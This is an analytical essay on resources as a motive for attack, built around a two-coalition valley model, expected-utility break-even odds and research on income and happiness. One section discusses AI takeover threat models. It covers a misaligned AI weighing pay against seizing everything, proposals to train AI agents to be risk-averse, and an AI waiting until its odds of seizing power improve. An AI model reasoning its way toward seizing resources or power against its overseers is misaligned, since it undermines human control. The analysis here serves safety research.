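# Finite resources as a motive for conflict: when a coalition would attack others for land, energy, compute and money

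## What is a resource motive for attack?

A resource motive for attack is the prospect of getting or using the land, energy, raw materials, computing power, money or luxuries that others hold. Philosophers, economists and historians of war have written about it for centuries, usually alongside other motives such as fear, hatred, religion and revenge. Writers on advanced AI have taken it up more recently because a group that controls a powerful AI might be able to take a great deal from everyone else at little risk. Almost everyone would like more of something, yet most neighbours live in peace most of the time, so wanting more is not enough by itself to start a war or a massacre. This may be partly because each further unit of a resource tends to be worth less than the last.

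The attacker is usually a coalition, meaning a group that acts together and shares what it gains. A coalition can be a state, a rebel faction, a firm, or the handful of people who control a powerful AI.

Suppose two coalitions, North and South, share a valley of 100 equal plots. Each holds 50 and can feed itself, and their populations are equal. North has no grievance against South and no reason to expect an attack from it, but is considering whether to take South's half. If North attacks and wins, it will hold all 100 plots. If it attacks and loses, it may end up with none. If it doesn't attack, it keeps its 50.

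### Gain, fear and hatred

North's motive here is purely a resource motive. If the southerners left the valley, North would have everything it wanted and no further reason to hurt them. A North that wanted revenge would pursue them, and one that wanted to convert them to its creed would regret their departure. If a flood permanently ruined South's fields, North would lose its reason to attack, whereas a North that feared South's growing strength might welcome the flood.

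The English philosopher Hobbes drew a similar line in *Leviathan* in 1651. He named three causes of quarrel: competition, which makes men invade for gain; diffidence, by which he meant distrust, which makes them invade for safety; and glory, which makes them fight over reputation, even over a smile or a difference of opinion. He also saw that the three are hard to separate, because when some people conquer more than their safety requires, others who would be content with modest bounds cannot survive by only defending themselves and have to conquer too. In the valley, North's desire for South's plots can give both coalitions a reason to fight, because South may strike first if it suspects what North wants, even if South wants none of North's plots.

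In real cases, motives are harder to separate. *R. J. Rummel on Genocide* lists material gain as one motive for genocide, alongside perceived threat, hatred or envy, and the wish to remake or purify a society. In *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2013) examines 94 wars since 1648 that involved great powers or states aspiring to become them. He attributes only 8 to material interest, most of them in the eighteenth century, and 19 to security. Standing, the wish for honour and rank, was a primary or secondary motive in 62, and revenge played a part in 11. The counts add up to more than 94 because motives overlap, and Lebow says that material interest sometimes underlay another motive. He covers only wars between states, which leaves out civil wars and much of the violence by which settlers took land. The figure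 of 8 is therefore good evidence that great powers seldom fight each other mainly for profit, but much weaker evidence about a strong group facing a weak one.

Eric Drexler, who writes on the long-run effects of AI, gives resources a larger role. His essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* describes competition for resources as an underlying cause of conflicts over religion, ethnicity, grievance and insecurity, though he grants that these now drive conflict independently. The two views are compatible, since Drexler is explaining the origin of the motives that Lebow describes in leaders who went to war. Lebow's kind of evidence is more useful for predicting what North will do. Ancient competition for land may explain why people are quick to hate their neighbours, but if North attacks out of hatred, it will not stop when it has enough land.

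Wanting a resource to use directly also differs from wanting it as a means to power. North might want more plots so that its people eat better, or so that it can feed a larger army. Both are resource motives, but they have different limits, because people can eat only so much, while how large an army North needs depends on the size of other armies. Power is also useful for nearly any other aim. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes Katja Grace's observation that anyone who wants things to go a certain way has reason to control whatever gives leverage over the outcome, which could include all the resources in the universe.

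### Four ways to get what others hold

North could trade for the plots by offering something South values more. It could extort them by threatening South with harm. It could seize them and let the southerners live as subjects or refugees, or it could kill the southerners.

The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Taking by brute force means overcoming the victim's strength, and it can achieve only what needs no cooperation. North can drag the southerners off their land by force, but to make them farm it for North's benefit it has to threaten them. A threat is meant to influence the victim's choices, so the extortionist has to know what the victim values, and the victim has to believe that giving in will end the danger. The threat works best when the extortionist never has to carry it out. Schelling's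 example is the American capture of Mexico City in 1847, after which the United States traded the capital back for everything it wanted from the war.

There is no sharp line between trade and extortion. *Settler colonialism, coercion and activism*, a 2020 game-theory paper, models a settler state that buys land from Indigenous peoples and can also use violence against them. The state uses violence strategically to lower the price it pays. Such a sale is partly robbery, even though the state pays for the land and may sign a treaty.

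Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers and Indians on the American frontier fought or negotiated according to the relative costs of raiding and trading, as The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, while battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The change followed the creation of a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before that, settlers who hoped to take land by force mostly had to fight in person or call on a nearby militia. The timing fits the theory, though other things changed in those decades too, and a count of treaties will overstate peaceful trade if violence stood behind many of the bargains. Still, the lesson for the valley is that North is more likely to attack if the people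 who get the plots are not the people who do the fighting.

### From taking to killing

A coalition can have a reason to take South's plots without having a reason to kill the southerners, since their deaths would not make the land more productive. Killing also has disadvantages for the attackers, because people who expect to die whatever they do have no reason to surrender, and the dead cannot work or pay taxes. Even groups that want to be rid of another group have options besides killing. PBS's *Worse Than War* lists extermination as one of five, alongside transformation (destroying the group's identity), repression, expulsion and prevention of reproduction.

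Wanting the plots can still give North a reason to kill their owners. The owners may resist, so that North cannot get the plots without killing at least those who defend them. They may also come back later. Schelling recounts that Genghis Khan, early in his career, followed a Mongol creed that the vanquished could never be friends of the victors, so the vanquished had to die for the victors to be safe. Later, though he still wanted conquest, he found captives more useful alive and drove them ahead of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

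Survivors also consume resources. If North wants the valley's whole harvest, each Southerner who stays leaves less for North, unless their work is worth at least as much as the food they eat. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *Strategic Mass Killings*, predict that mass killings are most likely where income from natural resources is large, labour is unproductive, the population is polarised, and institutions constrain how groups share the resource income. An oil field can produce income with few workers, so a ruler who relies on one loses little income when people die. Their data on countries and ethnic groups support the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds.

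Finally, the owners may need the resource to stay alive. If North diverts the river to its own fields, South starves, whether or not North meant to kill anyone. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* gives an extreme case: an AI that consumed the sun for energy would kill everyone without needing anything from their bodies.

### Which resources are worth seizing?

Resources can be sorted mainly by asking whether an attacker can seize them and still have something useful, whether one person's use excludes another's, and whether people reach a point where they want no more. The last column of the table below gives only a first guess at the third answer, because the evidence on human wants needs separate treatment.

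| Resource | Can an attacker seize it? | Does one use exclude another? | Does the want run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and space | Yes; the owners cannot move or hide it | Mostly | For homes and food, largely; for the best sites, no |
| Energy and matter | Yes, at wells, dams and stockpiles | Yes | For comfort, largely; for expansion, perhaps never |
| Raw materials | Yes, though mines need workers and equipment | Yes, though recycling helps | Depends on what people make from them |
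| Compute | Yes, if the chips survive and have power | Yes for chips; no for software and results | Unclear |
| Money | Gold, yes; a bank balance, only if others honour it | Yes | Depends on what it buys |
| Luxuries | Objects, yes; skilled service, only with the servers' cooperation | Usually | For comforts, often; for marks of rank, no |

Compute means the chips used to train and run AI systems, and the power those chips need. It is a mixed case, because a chip can do only so much work in an hour, but anyone can copy a finished program without taking it from its owner. A group that wants knowledge therefore has far less reason to attack than a group that wants the machines.

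Money is a claim on what other people produce, so an attacker who seizes it but wrecks their economy may find that it buys little. Luxuries include many positional goods, whose worth depends on having more of them than others do. If everyone gets a larger house, nobody rises in rank, so growth can satisfy people's desire for space without satisfying their desire for status.

The motives for taking different resources overlap because people can trade most of these resources for one another. Someone who has all the land he wants to use may still want more to sell so that he can buy compute. He will stop wanting more of a tradable resource only when he also wants nothing more that it can buy.

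### Worth less is still worth something

The marginal value of a resource is what one more unit is worth to someone, given what they already have. Value is linear if twice the resources are always twice as good, so no finite amount satisfies the want. Marginal value diminishes if each further unit is worth less than the one before. A want is satiable if some finite amount meets it fully or almost fully.

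The table shows what each pattern could mean for North. The units are arbitrary, and North's current 50 plots have a value of 50 on every scale. In the middle column, each doubling of North's plots adds 10 to their value.

| Plots North holds | Linear value | Diminishing marginal value | Satiable want, full at 50 plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 40 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 75 | 56 | 50 |
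| 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 |

Taking the whole valley would add 50 for a North with linear value, 10 for one with diminishing marginal value, and nothing for one that wants no more than 50 plots. With diminishing marginal value, the fifty-first plot is worth about 0.29 and the hundredth about half that, 0.14. This smaller gain would still be a reason to take South's land if North could do it safely, at no cost and with no qualms. Whether the gain outweighs the risk of losing depends on how fast marginal value falls.

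People often confuse diminishing returns on resources with a satiable desire for them. In a long argument on the forum LessWrong, recorded in *All of gRR's Comments + Replies*, the user gRR doubted that anyone who had thought everything through would kill just to have more of some resource. An opponent offered space, mass and energy, natural resources, computing power, and money and luxuries in finite supply. gRR replied that "you only need so much of them", and later appealed to diminishing returns and a threshold beyond which more resources add nothing. gRR's argument depends on the threshold. If returns only diminished, more resources would still have some value, and gRR would need another reason for restraint, such as the danger of the attack or concern for the victims.

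Linear value need not come from greed. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* notes that a large enough increase in total wealth could end conflict among people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and acting on those wishes takes resources. If North wants as many shrines or happy people as possible, it will always have a use for more land.

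### What people would want on reflection

gRR's claim was about extrapolated volition: what a person would want if they knew more, had considered the arguments and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but in a clear sense he wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very advanced AI should carry out: roughly, the wishes that most people would share after such a process. He does not mean a simple majority vote, since a strong wish of a few can outweigh a weak wish of many. In a darker example Fred decides to murder Steve and says that he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve and would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves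 the murder out of Fred's volition. North's wish for South's plots is a harder case, because it need not rest on hatred or on any mistake about the facts.

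## How much does diminishing marginal value reduce the gain from attack?

North can keep its 50 plots by staying at peace. Suppose that if it attacks, the armies wreck ditches and barns and destroy a tenth of the valley's 100 plots. Victory would then leave North with 90 plots. Suppose also that defeat would leave it with 5 in the hills. As shares of the original valley, peace gives North 0.5, victory 0.9 and defeat 0.05. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on North's chance of winning and how much it values each outcome.

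Write u for the value of an outcome to North and p for its chance of winning. An attack is then worth p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(loss) on average, while peace is worth u(peace). Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = [u(peace) − u(loss)] / [u(win) − u(loss)]

The top of the fraction is what North could lose by giving up peace, and the bottom is the difference in value to North between victory and defeat. If North's chance of winning is higher than this fraction, attack is worth more to it than peace. The formula counts only what North holds at the end, so it leaves out soldiers' lives, scruples about killing, and any gains from trading with neighbours.

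Economists often describe diminishing marginal value with one number, the curvature η. The value of x plots is x^(1−η)/(1−η), or the natural logarithm ln x when η is 1. Doubling a holding therefore divides the value of one more plot by 2^η. When η is 0, another plot is always worth the same. When η is 1, each doubling halves the value of another plot, and when η is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. Estimates of η for real people vary, so the table gives North's break-even probability for all three values. The last column is for a milder defeat that leaves North with 25 plots.

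| Curvature (η) | Defeat leaves 5 plots | Defeat leaves 25 plots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

With linear value, North needs a 0.45/0.85 chance of winning to break even, which is slightly better than even odds. With logarithmic value, it needs a chance of ln 10 / ln 18, or odds of about four to one. With η = 2, it needs odds of about twenty to one.

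Most of this caution comes from the plots North could lose. On the logarithmic scale, it risks losing 2.30 (the fall from 50 plots to 5) to gain 0.59 (the rise from 50 to 90), though the numbers of plots are nearly equal. If North would lose less in defeat, it could attack with less confidence of winning. An attacker that loses nothing by failing, such as a raider who can always retreat safely, has a break-even probability of zero at any curvature. If defeat left North with no plots, the logarithm would be minus infinity and North would attack only if victory were certain. People sometimes risk everything in real wars, so the logarithm is a poor guide when holdings could fall close to zero.

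The single number η also covers both dislike of risk and having little use for more resources, though a coalition can have one without the other. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who takes a small certain sum over a small chance of a much larger one, who may dislike risk or may have no use for the larger sum. If North were certain to win, its rulers would attack if only their dislike of risk had been holding them back, but not if they had no use for more land.

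### When the gain is sure and free

Suppose South's army dies of fever and North can take the valley without a fight. Nothing would be destroyed, so North would hold all 100 plots. Its chance of winning is now 1, which is above every figure in the table, so North gains from attacking whatever the curvature, unless 50 plots already give it everything it wants.

Curvature still matters if North weighs the gain against something other than land. Measured by what one more plot is worth to North today, the extra 50 plots are worth 50 plots if value is linear, about 35 if it is logarithmic, and 25 if η is 2. A scruple about driving out the southerners that weighed as much as 30 of today's plots would therefore restrain North only if η is 2. Even this quite steep curvature removes only half of the gain, so the scruple has to outweigh the other half.

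### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

If South has its army back and both sides think they are equally likely to win a war, each faces a half chance of 90 plots and a half chance of 5, an average of 47.5. A coalition with linear value would accept any sure share above 47.5. For a coalition with logarithmic value, the war is worth the same as a sure share of about 21 plots (the square root of 90 × 5), and with η at 2 it is worth between 9 and 10. Two logarithmic coalitions would both prefer an equal split, or even a split of 30 and 70, to a war.

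Logarithmic coalitions would prefer an equal split to war even if the fighting destroyed nothing. Suppose each side had an even chance of winning, and the winner got 95 plots and the loser 5. Linear coalitions would be indifferent between the contest and an equal split, but logarithmic ones would value the contest at about 22 plots, compared with 50 for the split. The split works like insurance, because each side gives up plots that would be worth little to it if it won in return for plots that would be worth a great deal to it if it lost.

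Both sides gain from the agreement while neither knows who will win. But once North learns that it is almost sure to win, it is choosing between 50 plots and a nearly certain 90, and diminishing value gives it no reason to keep the agreement. Bargains can also fail for other reasons.

### Would a thousand times more blunt greed?

In a 2018 talk and a 2024 essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that the prospect of enormous wealth from AI-driven production could make fighting over shares look pointless. He starts with two parties splitting a fixed total, so one's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other still ends up worse off than it began. In the valley, South would have 15 plots out of 150, down from 50 today. But if the total grows a thousandfold, a 10% share would give South 10,000 plots, 200 times what it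 has now.

From today's position, getting a reasonable share of the expansion therefore matters far more than getting the larger share. On the logarithmic scale, going from 50 plots to 50,000 adds ln 1000, or 6.9, while going from 50,000 to 90,000 adds only 0.59. Drexler also says in the 2018 talk that someone who tries to grab nearly everything will meet resistance, and he thinks this risk makes the attempt worth less than nothing.

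But if North will get the 6.9 whether or not it fights, only the 0.59 matters to its decision. Moving from 50 plots to 90 in today's valley is also worth 0.59, because under logarithmic value a move from 50% to 90% of the total is worth ln 1.8 at every scale. The break-even probability also stays at 0.80 if North's resources under peace, victory and defeat all become a thousand times larger, and the scale cancels in the same way for any other fixed η.

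Scale can change the size of the gain compared with downsides that don't grow, such as lives lost or a bad conscience. Making all resources 1,000 times larger multiplies the gain from victory by 1,000^(1−η). If η is 2, the gain shrinks to a thousandth of its original size, so a modest scruple could outweigh it. If η is 1, the gain stays the same. If η is below 1, abundance strengthens the motive to attack, because the gain becomes larger, by about 32 times when η is 0.5 and by 1,000 times when value is linear.

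Drexler's argument is stronger if a losing attacker would forfeit its share of the expansion. If today's whole valley counts as 1, North might get 500 from peace, 900 from victory and only 0.05 from defeat, the same as if it lost a war today. The logarithmic break-even probability is then ln 10,000 / ln 18,000, or about 0.94, while the linear one rises only from 0.53 to 0.56. If war would also ruin the expansion for the winner, so that victory brought only 0.9, even a certain win would not justify an attack at any curvature.

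This protection lasts only until the expansion happens. After that, a defeated North might keep 5% of the enlarged total, and the logarithmic figure falls back to 0.80. The best time for an agreement is therefore early, while both sides still stand to lose the expansion.

Drexler recognizes that his logarithmic curve isn't enough to establish the conclusion by itself. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption. On a logarithmic curve, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. But he says most people would be much more eager to double their present income than to double a life-changing windfall. He concludes that the value people put on outcomes depends on the position from which they view them, and that a single decision about a huge change differs from a series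 of decisions about small ones.

Drexler is probably right about most people, but his example has two possible explanations. One is that η is above 1 for personal consumption over that range, which the ordinary formula already covers. The other is that people judge outcomes against what they have now. That kind of restraint could wear off, since someone who has lived on $100 million for ten years no longer judges the second $100 million from the position of someone earning $100,000. Either way, the example concerns personal consumption, and a coalition that wants as many shrines as possible, or command over its neighbours, may see a large difference between half and nine-tenths of the resources. Drexler grants that the value people place on power over others remains a problem.

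### Does scarcity make people take more?

The cancellation that is a problem for Drexler's argument also appears in economic models of taking from others. In *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, a Brown University working paper, Grossman and Mendoza (2002) tried to explain why people fight more when resources are scarce, and found that standard assumptions don't imply that they do. If people value consumption logarithmically and production is Cobb-Douglas (output is a product of fixed powers of labour and resources), the effort people spend on taking doesn't depend on how rich they are.

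In the simplest version of the model, a large number of identical people draw on a common pool, such as fish in the sea. Each person divides his time between taking and leisure, and his share of the pool equals his share of the total effort put into taking. If α is the weight he gives to consumption and γ the larger weight he gives to leisure, he spends a fraction α/γ of his time on taking, whatever the size of the pool. Doubling the pool doubles what he gets from an hour of taking but halves the value of each unit to him. In some earlier models, which assumed that output or value was linear, people put more effort into taking when the pool is richer. This matches the pattern in the valley, where a larger total raises the gain from attack when value is linear but doesn't change it when value is logarithmic.

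Grossman and Mendoza then make survival depend on consumption. Below a threshold of starvation a person has no chance of living into the next period. Just above it a little more food helps enormously, and far above it hardly at all. With a large population, the share of time that people spend on taking becomes

R = [α + q′(E) × E × (v − x)] / γ, up to a maximum of 1

Here E is the amount of resources per head, q′(E) is how much a little more consumption raises the chance of survival, and v − x is how much better it is to survive than to die. Suppose α is 1 and γ is 4. Without the survival term, people spend a quarter of their time on taking. If scarcity raises that term to 1, they spend half, and if it reaches 3, they spend all of it.

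The result depends on the assumption that q′(E) rises faster than E falls as resources become scarcer, which means that the curvature of the survival benefit is greater than 1. This is consistent with the valley example's result about scale. Wealth doesn't affect the motive to take when the curvature is exactly 1, and weakens it only when the curvature is higher.

People who expect abundance in the future take more now, because the value of surviving, v, includes everything they expect to enjoy later, which gives them more reason to stay alive until then. When resources are scarce enough, expecting abundance can leave everyone worse off, because people lose more through the extra effort they spend on taking than they gain from the better future. Grossman and Mendoza call this the paradox of anticipated abundance. It arises only when people are poor now and expect to be rich later, not when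 abundance is permanent.

This conflicts with Drexler's hope that expecting abundance will calm people down, though the two could both be right about different groups. The paradox applies to hungry people but not to well-fed people, because consuming more barely improves a well-fed person's chance of survival. The logic might also apply to a rich coalition that expected to share in the expansion only if it held some minimum of land or compute when the growth began, since being shut out would then be equivalent to starving. The model doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that everyone is identical and nobody commands an army.

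Grossman and Mendoza cite suggestive historical cases, including Easter Island, where violence reportedly followed the loss of the coconut palms, and premodern China, where famines repeatedly set off fights over food and property. They use these cases to motivate their theory but don't test it against them. They also treat a peaceful scramble, a division under threat and a violent struggle as the same thing, so their model is evidence about how hard people compete when they are hungry, but it provides little evidence about when that competition becomes violent.

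### Gambling near subsistence

The break-even formula gives very different results close to starvation. Suppose a drought leaves North's people with a one-in-ten chance of surviving the winter if they stay at peace. Victory would raise that to nine in ten, and defeat would mean death. If survival is all they care about, the break-even probability of victory is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If staying at peace meant certain death, any chance of winning would be enough. Grossman and Mendoza quote the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who wrote that under such pressure people face "a choice between fighting and starving".

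Marginal value doesn't diminish while a coalition has less than it needs to survive. If North needs 40 plots to live, the first 39 do little for it and the fortieth does a great deal, so a gamble on getting 40 is better than a guaranteed smaller share. Suppose the drought leaves only 60 usable plots in the valley and each coalition needs 40. An equal split of 30 each would kill everyone, while a contest would let one side live. Drawing lots would give each side the same chance without a war, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

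A group slightly above the threshold should behave in the opposite way. If North holds 42 plots and needs 40, it should avoid almost any gamble in which it could lose three plots. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) treats the general case, in which agents who must stop once their resources run out can become either more or less willing to take risks. The paper also considers agents who act for someone else and face a different risk of ruin. A ruler could be such an agent. If North's people would get through a bad harvest but its king would lose his throne over it, he may gamble on a war that they would have good reason to avoid.

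A desperate group therefore needs lower odds of winning to make an attack worthwhile, though hunger may well lower its actual odds too. This exception doesn't excuse an attack by a comfortable coalition, because North with 50 good plots is far from the part of the curve where gambling is worthwhile.

### Making AI agents cautious about resources

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose deliberately training AI agents to value additional resources much less as they gain more. They consider an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended and which could cooperate for pay or try to seize everything. If it values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of success, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from rebelling. Their suggested curve is u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth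 in dollars, so no prize is worth more than 1. An AI with this curve would choose a 51% chance of being paid about $394 over a 50% chance of gaining the universe. In the online discussion of the paper, Thornley applies the break-even formula: pay worth $800 gives the AI a value of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%.

A logarithmic curve would not reduce the gain from attack enough, because it has no ceiling. Suppose an AI has $1 to fall back on, a wage worth $1,000, and a chance at a prize worth $10⁶⁰. With logarithmic value, its break-even probability is 3/60, or 5%. On the curve that Forethought recommends, η rises with wealth, from 1 at $100 to 8 at $800. The AI is therefore nearly satisfied by sums that its employers can easily afford, and it doesn't become more willing to take a given gamble as it gets richer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest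 that a similar aversion to risk may be a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world. That is plausible, but humans aren't trained to have a ceiling of a few hundred dollars, and their ambition may be much closer to the logarithmic case.

The curve can also be too steep. An even more risk-averse AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394. In the other direction, an AI with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller would need an offer of about $3.94 million. Thornley and MacAskill think that powerful agents would be worth even that much, so developers wouldn't have to get the level of risk aversion exactly right.

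It is uncertain whether they can hit it at all. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then gave it hypothetical choices over astronomical sums. After the best training, it picked the safe, cooperative option about 70% of the time, up from 2% before. That is a large change, but they acknowledge that a model that still gambles in three cases out of ten is not a failsafe. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a cautious character and trained four models to behave as if it described them. Two Gemma models took on the character much more readily than two Qwen models, and all four also came to prefer more short-sighted rewards, which was not a goal of the training.

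Without such training, most new models seem to be moving toward risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 remained cautious. The researchers warn that these stated choices in artificial lotteries may not predict what agents do with real power.

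Several commenters on *Risk-Averse AIs* raise problems that would remain even with a perfectly trained curve and that also apply to North. A cautious AI might wait until its odds are good enough, and North could likewise arm quietly until its chance of winning passed 0.80. Thornley replies that humans could buy a great deal from such an AI in the meantime, including safety research and evidence about its true goals. South might also use the delay to build walls, but only if it knew what North was planning.

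Another commenter suggests that when resources decide a winner-take-all war, their value may rise faster than linearly, because an amount too small to win is nearly useless. Thornley accepts the logic but doubts the premise, because even a fairly small chance that resources do some good without victory would make the AI cautious again.

The formula also omits the risk of being attacked while at peace. One critic of the proposal argues that an AI might seize power because rival AIs could do so first. In the valley, suppose North believes there is a 20% chance that South will attack even if North does not, leaving North with 5 plots. This risk lowers North's break-even probability by a fifth at any curvature, from 0.80 to 0.64 in the logarithmic case.

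## Which wants for resources run out?

Whether North could ever have enough land depends on what it wants the land for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes resource-satiable values, which a limited amount of resources can meet almost completely, from resource-insatiable ones, for which more resources always help. For example, a wish that every child in the valley has enough to eat is satiable, while a wish for as many shrines as possible is insatiable. The wish for shrines is also linear if the thousandth shrine counts for as much as the first.

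Bostrom points out that someone with linear value would stake the whole world on an even chance of doubling it. Strictly, such a person would be indifferent at even odds, but would accept at any better odds. The same reasoning applies to the doubled world, so a linear valuer who was offered a 51% chance each time would keep accepting. After ten rounds, the chance that anything was left would be about 1 in 840. Few people would take even the first bet, which suggests that few people's values are entirely linear, though part of what they value might be.

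### When a small share is enough

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider how to divide wealth once AI greatly exceeds human abilities. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. With 7.6 billion people, that would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times the size of the world economy in 2017. The 2017 economy would have to double only about six times to reach that size.

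In a world like that, whether the rich are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. If a state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its income, giving 0.1% instead of nothing would make a huge difference, but giving 10% instead of 0.1% might not matter much. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They give the example of a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming in a poor society but discourages it in a rich enough one, however slight the concern for animals.

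The argument covers only values that have some support, that nobody directly opposes, and that compete with stronger values only for resources. It also doesn't settle what happens to the resources beyond the small share. Most people have both satiable and insatiable wants, and as they get richer, they satisfy the satiable ones and want more resources only for the others.

Suppose North gets 100 units of value from comfort, all of it from its first 50 plots, and another 0.01 from each plot for building shrines. In today's valley, gaining 40 more plots would add only 0.4, so almost any scruple would stop an attack. If the valley were a thousand times larger, going from 50,000 plots to 90,000 would add 400, four times the value of all North's comfort. North's wish for shrines would be no stronger, but an attack would gain it far more land to build them on. If North cared even slightly about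 the southerners' lives, it would leave them 50 plots to live on, since it would give up only 0.5 by doing so, but it might still take their other 49,950.

### How fast does the value of money fall?

The best-known direct estimate of the curvature η comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007), which used six surveys that asked people about their household income and their happiness or life satisfaction. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and supplied about 212,000 responses, some from the same people in different years. The researchers assumed that happiness rises with income along a curve with a fixed η, and estimated the η that best fit the responses after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage, work and country.

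Each survey gave a figure between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). At that curvature, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone with $10,000 a year as to someone with $100,000. The surveys agree much more closely than estimates based on risky choices do. Layard and colleagues cite one study of game shows that found an η near zero and one of insurance buyers that found an η above 10.

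Their method assumes that a step from 6 to 7 on a happiness scale means as much as a step from 8 to 9. But people may compress the top of the scale, so that a step there stands for a larger gain in happiness. In one experiment, listeners who rated the length of noises from 1 to 7 did this with the longer noises. If people also do it with happiness, the value of extra money falls more slowly than the surveys suggest. Layard and colleagues found some compression, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) uses the time people take to answer as further evidence of how happy they are. Its results fit diminishing marginal happiness and clearly reject the opposite, though the test compares only three income levels and doesn't control for other differences between rich and poor.

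Taken literally, an η of 1.26 means that the want for money runs out, because total value approaches a ceiling, though slowly, whenever η is constant and above 1. Someone would need about 14 times their present income to get half of the value they could still gain, and about 7,000 times to get nine-tenths of it. If η were 1.16, the bottom of the confidence interval, getting nine-tenths would take 1.8 million times their present income.

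A small difference in η therefore determines whether a very rich coalition still wants more, though it hardly matters when comparing a teacher with a surgeon. The surveys can't settle whether such a coalition would want more, because Layard and colleagues studied people aged 30 to 55 and left out the extremes of income. They also say they can't infer anything from their results about unsystematic differences in η between individuals. This is a serious gap because the people who control a coalition may want far more than the average survey respondent.

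### Does happiness stop rising with income?

*High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) found that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, even above about $75,000 a year, where their daily emotions stopped improving. The popular claim that money stops buying happiness at that income comes from the finding about emotions. The paper used more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey in 2008 and 2009. People said whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of the previous day, and rated their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The life rating rose by 0.23 between the third-highest income group and the second-highest, and by another 0.23 between that group and the highest, which began at $120,000.

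Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no plateau in daily feelings either. He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who answered questions on their phones at random moments about how they felt. They answered on a continuous scale, which, unlike a yes-or-no question, let happy people report being happier still. Average wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below and above $80,000. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, though their incomes were close to the national pattern.

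Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that wellbeing stopped rising with income at about $100,000, but only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. They suggest that money does little for the miseries that remain above that income, such as bereavement and depression. Above $100,000, wellbeing kept rising at about the same rate in the middle of the happiness range, and rose faster than before among the happiest 30%.

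The effect of income on happiness is small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or roughly 1.2 points for each doubling. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. The surveys give little support to the idea of "enough" income, beyond which happiness stops rising, but they also suggest that someone who is already comfortable would gain too little happiness from attacking a neighbour to make it worthwhile.

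*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy samples, one of 49 people and one of 2,129. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires* describes them as members of the Forbes 400 list and millionaires from around the world. The wealthy people's life satisfaction was close to 6 on a 7-point scale, compared with just above 4 for people on low incomes, and was clearly higher than that of people earning more than $500,000 a year. The gap between the wealthy and the middle was nearly three times the gap between the middle and the poor. But many more doublings separate a middle income from a fortune than a low income from a middle one, so the larger gap doesn't show that the marginal value of money rises.

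*The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, found that among more than 4,000 millionaires, greater wealth was associated with greater happiness only above $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. Millionaires who had earned their fortunes were also moderately happier than those who had inherited them. If earning a fortune is part of what makes it satisfying, money taken by force may satisfy less than the same sum earned, though the study did not examine wealth taken by force.

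All of these studies compare different people at different incomes. They don't follow someone who becomes a thousand times richer, and cheerful people may find it easier to get rich.

### When everyone gets richer

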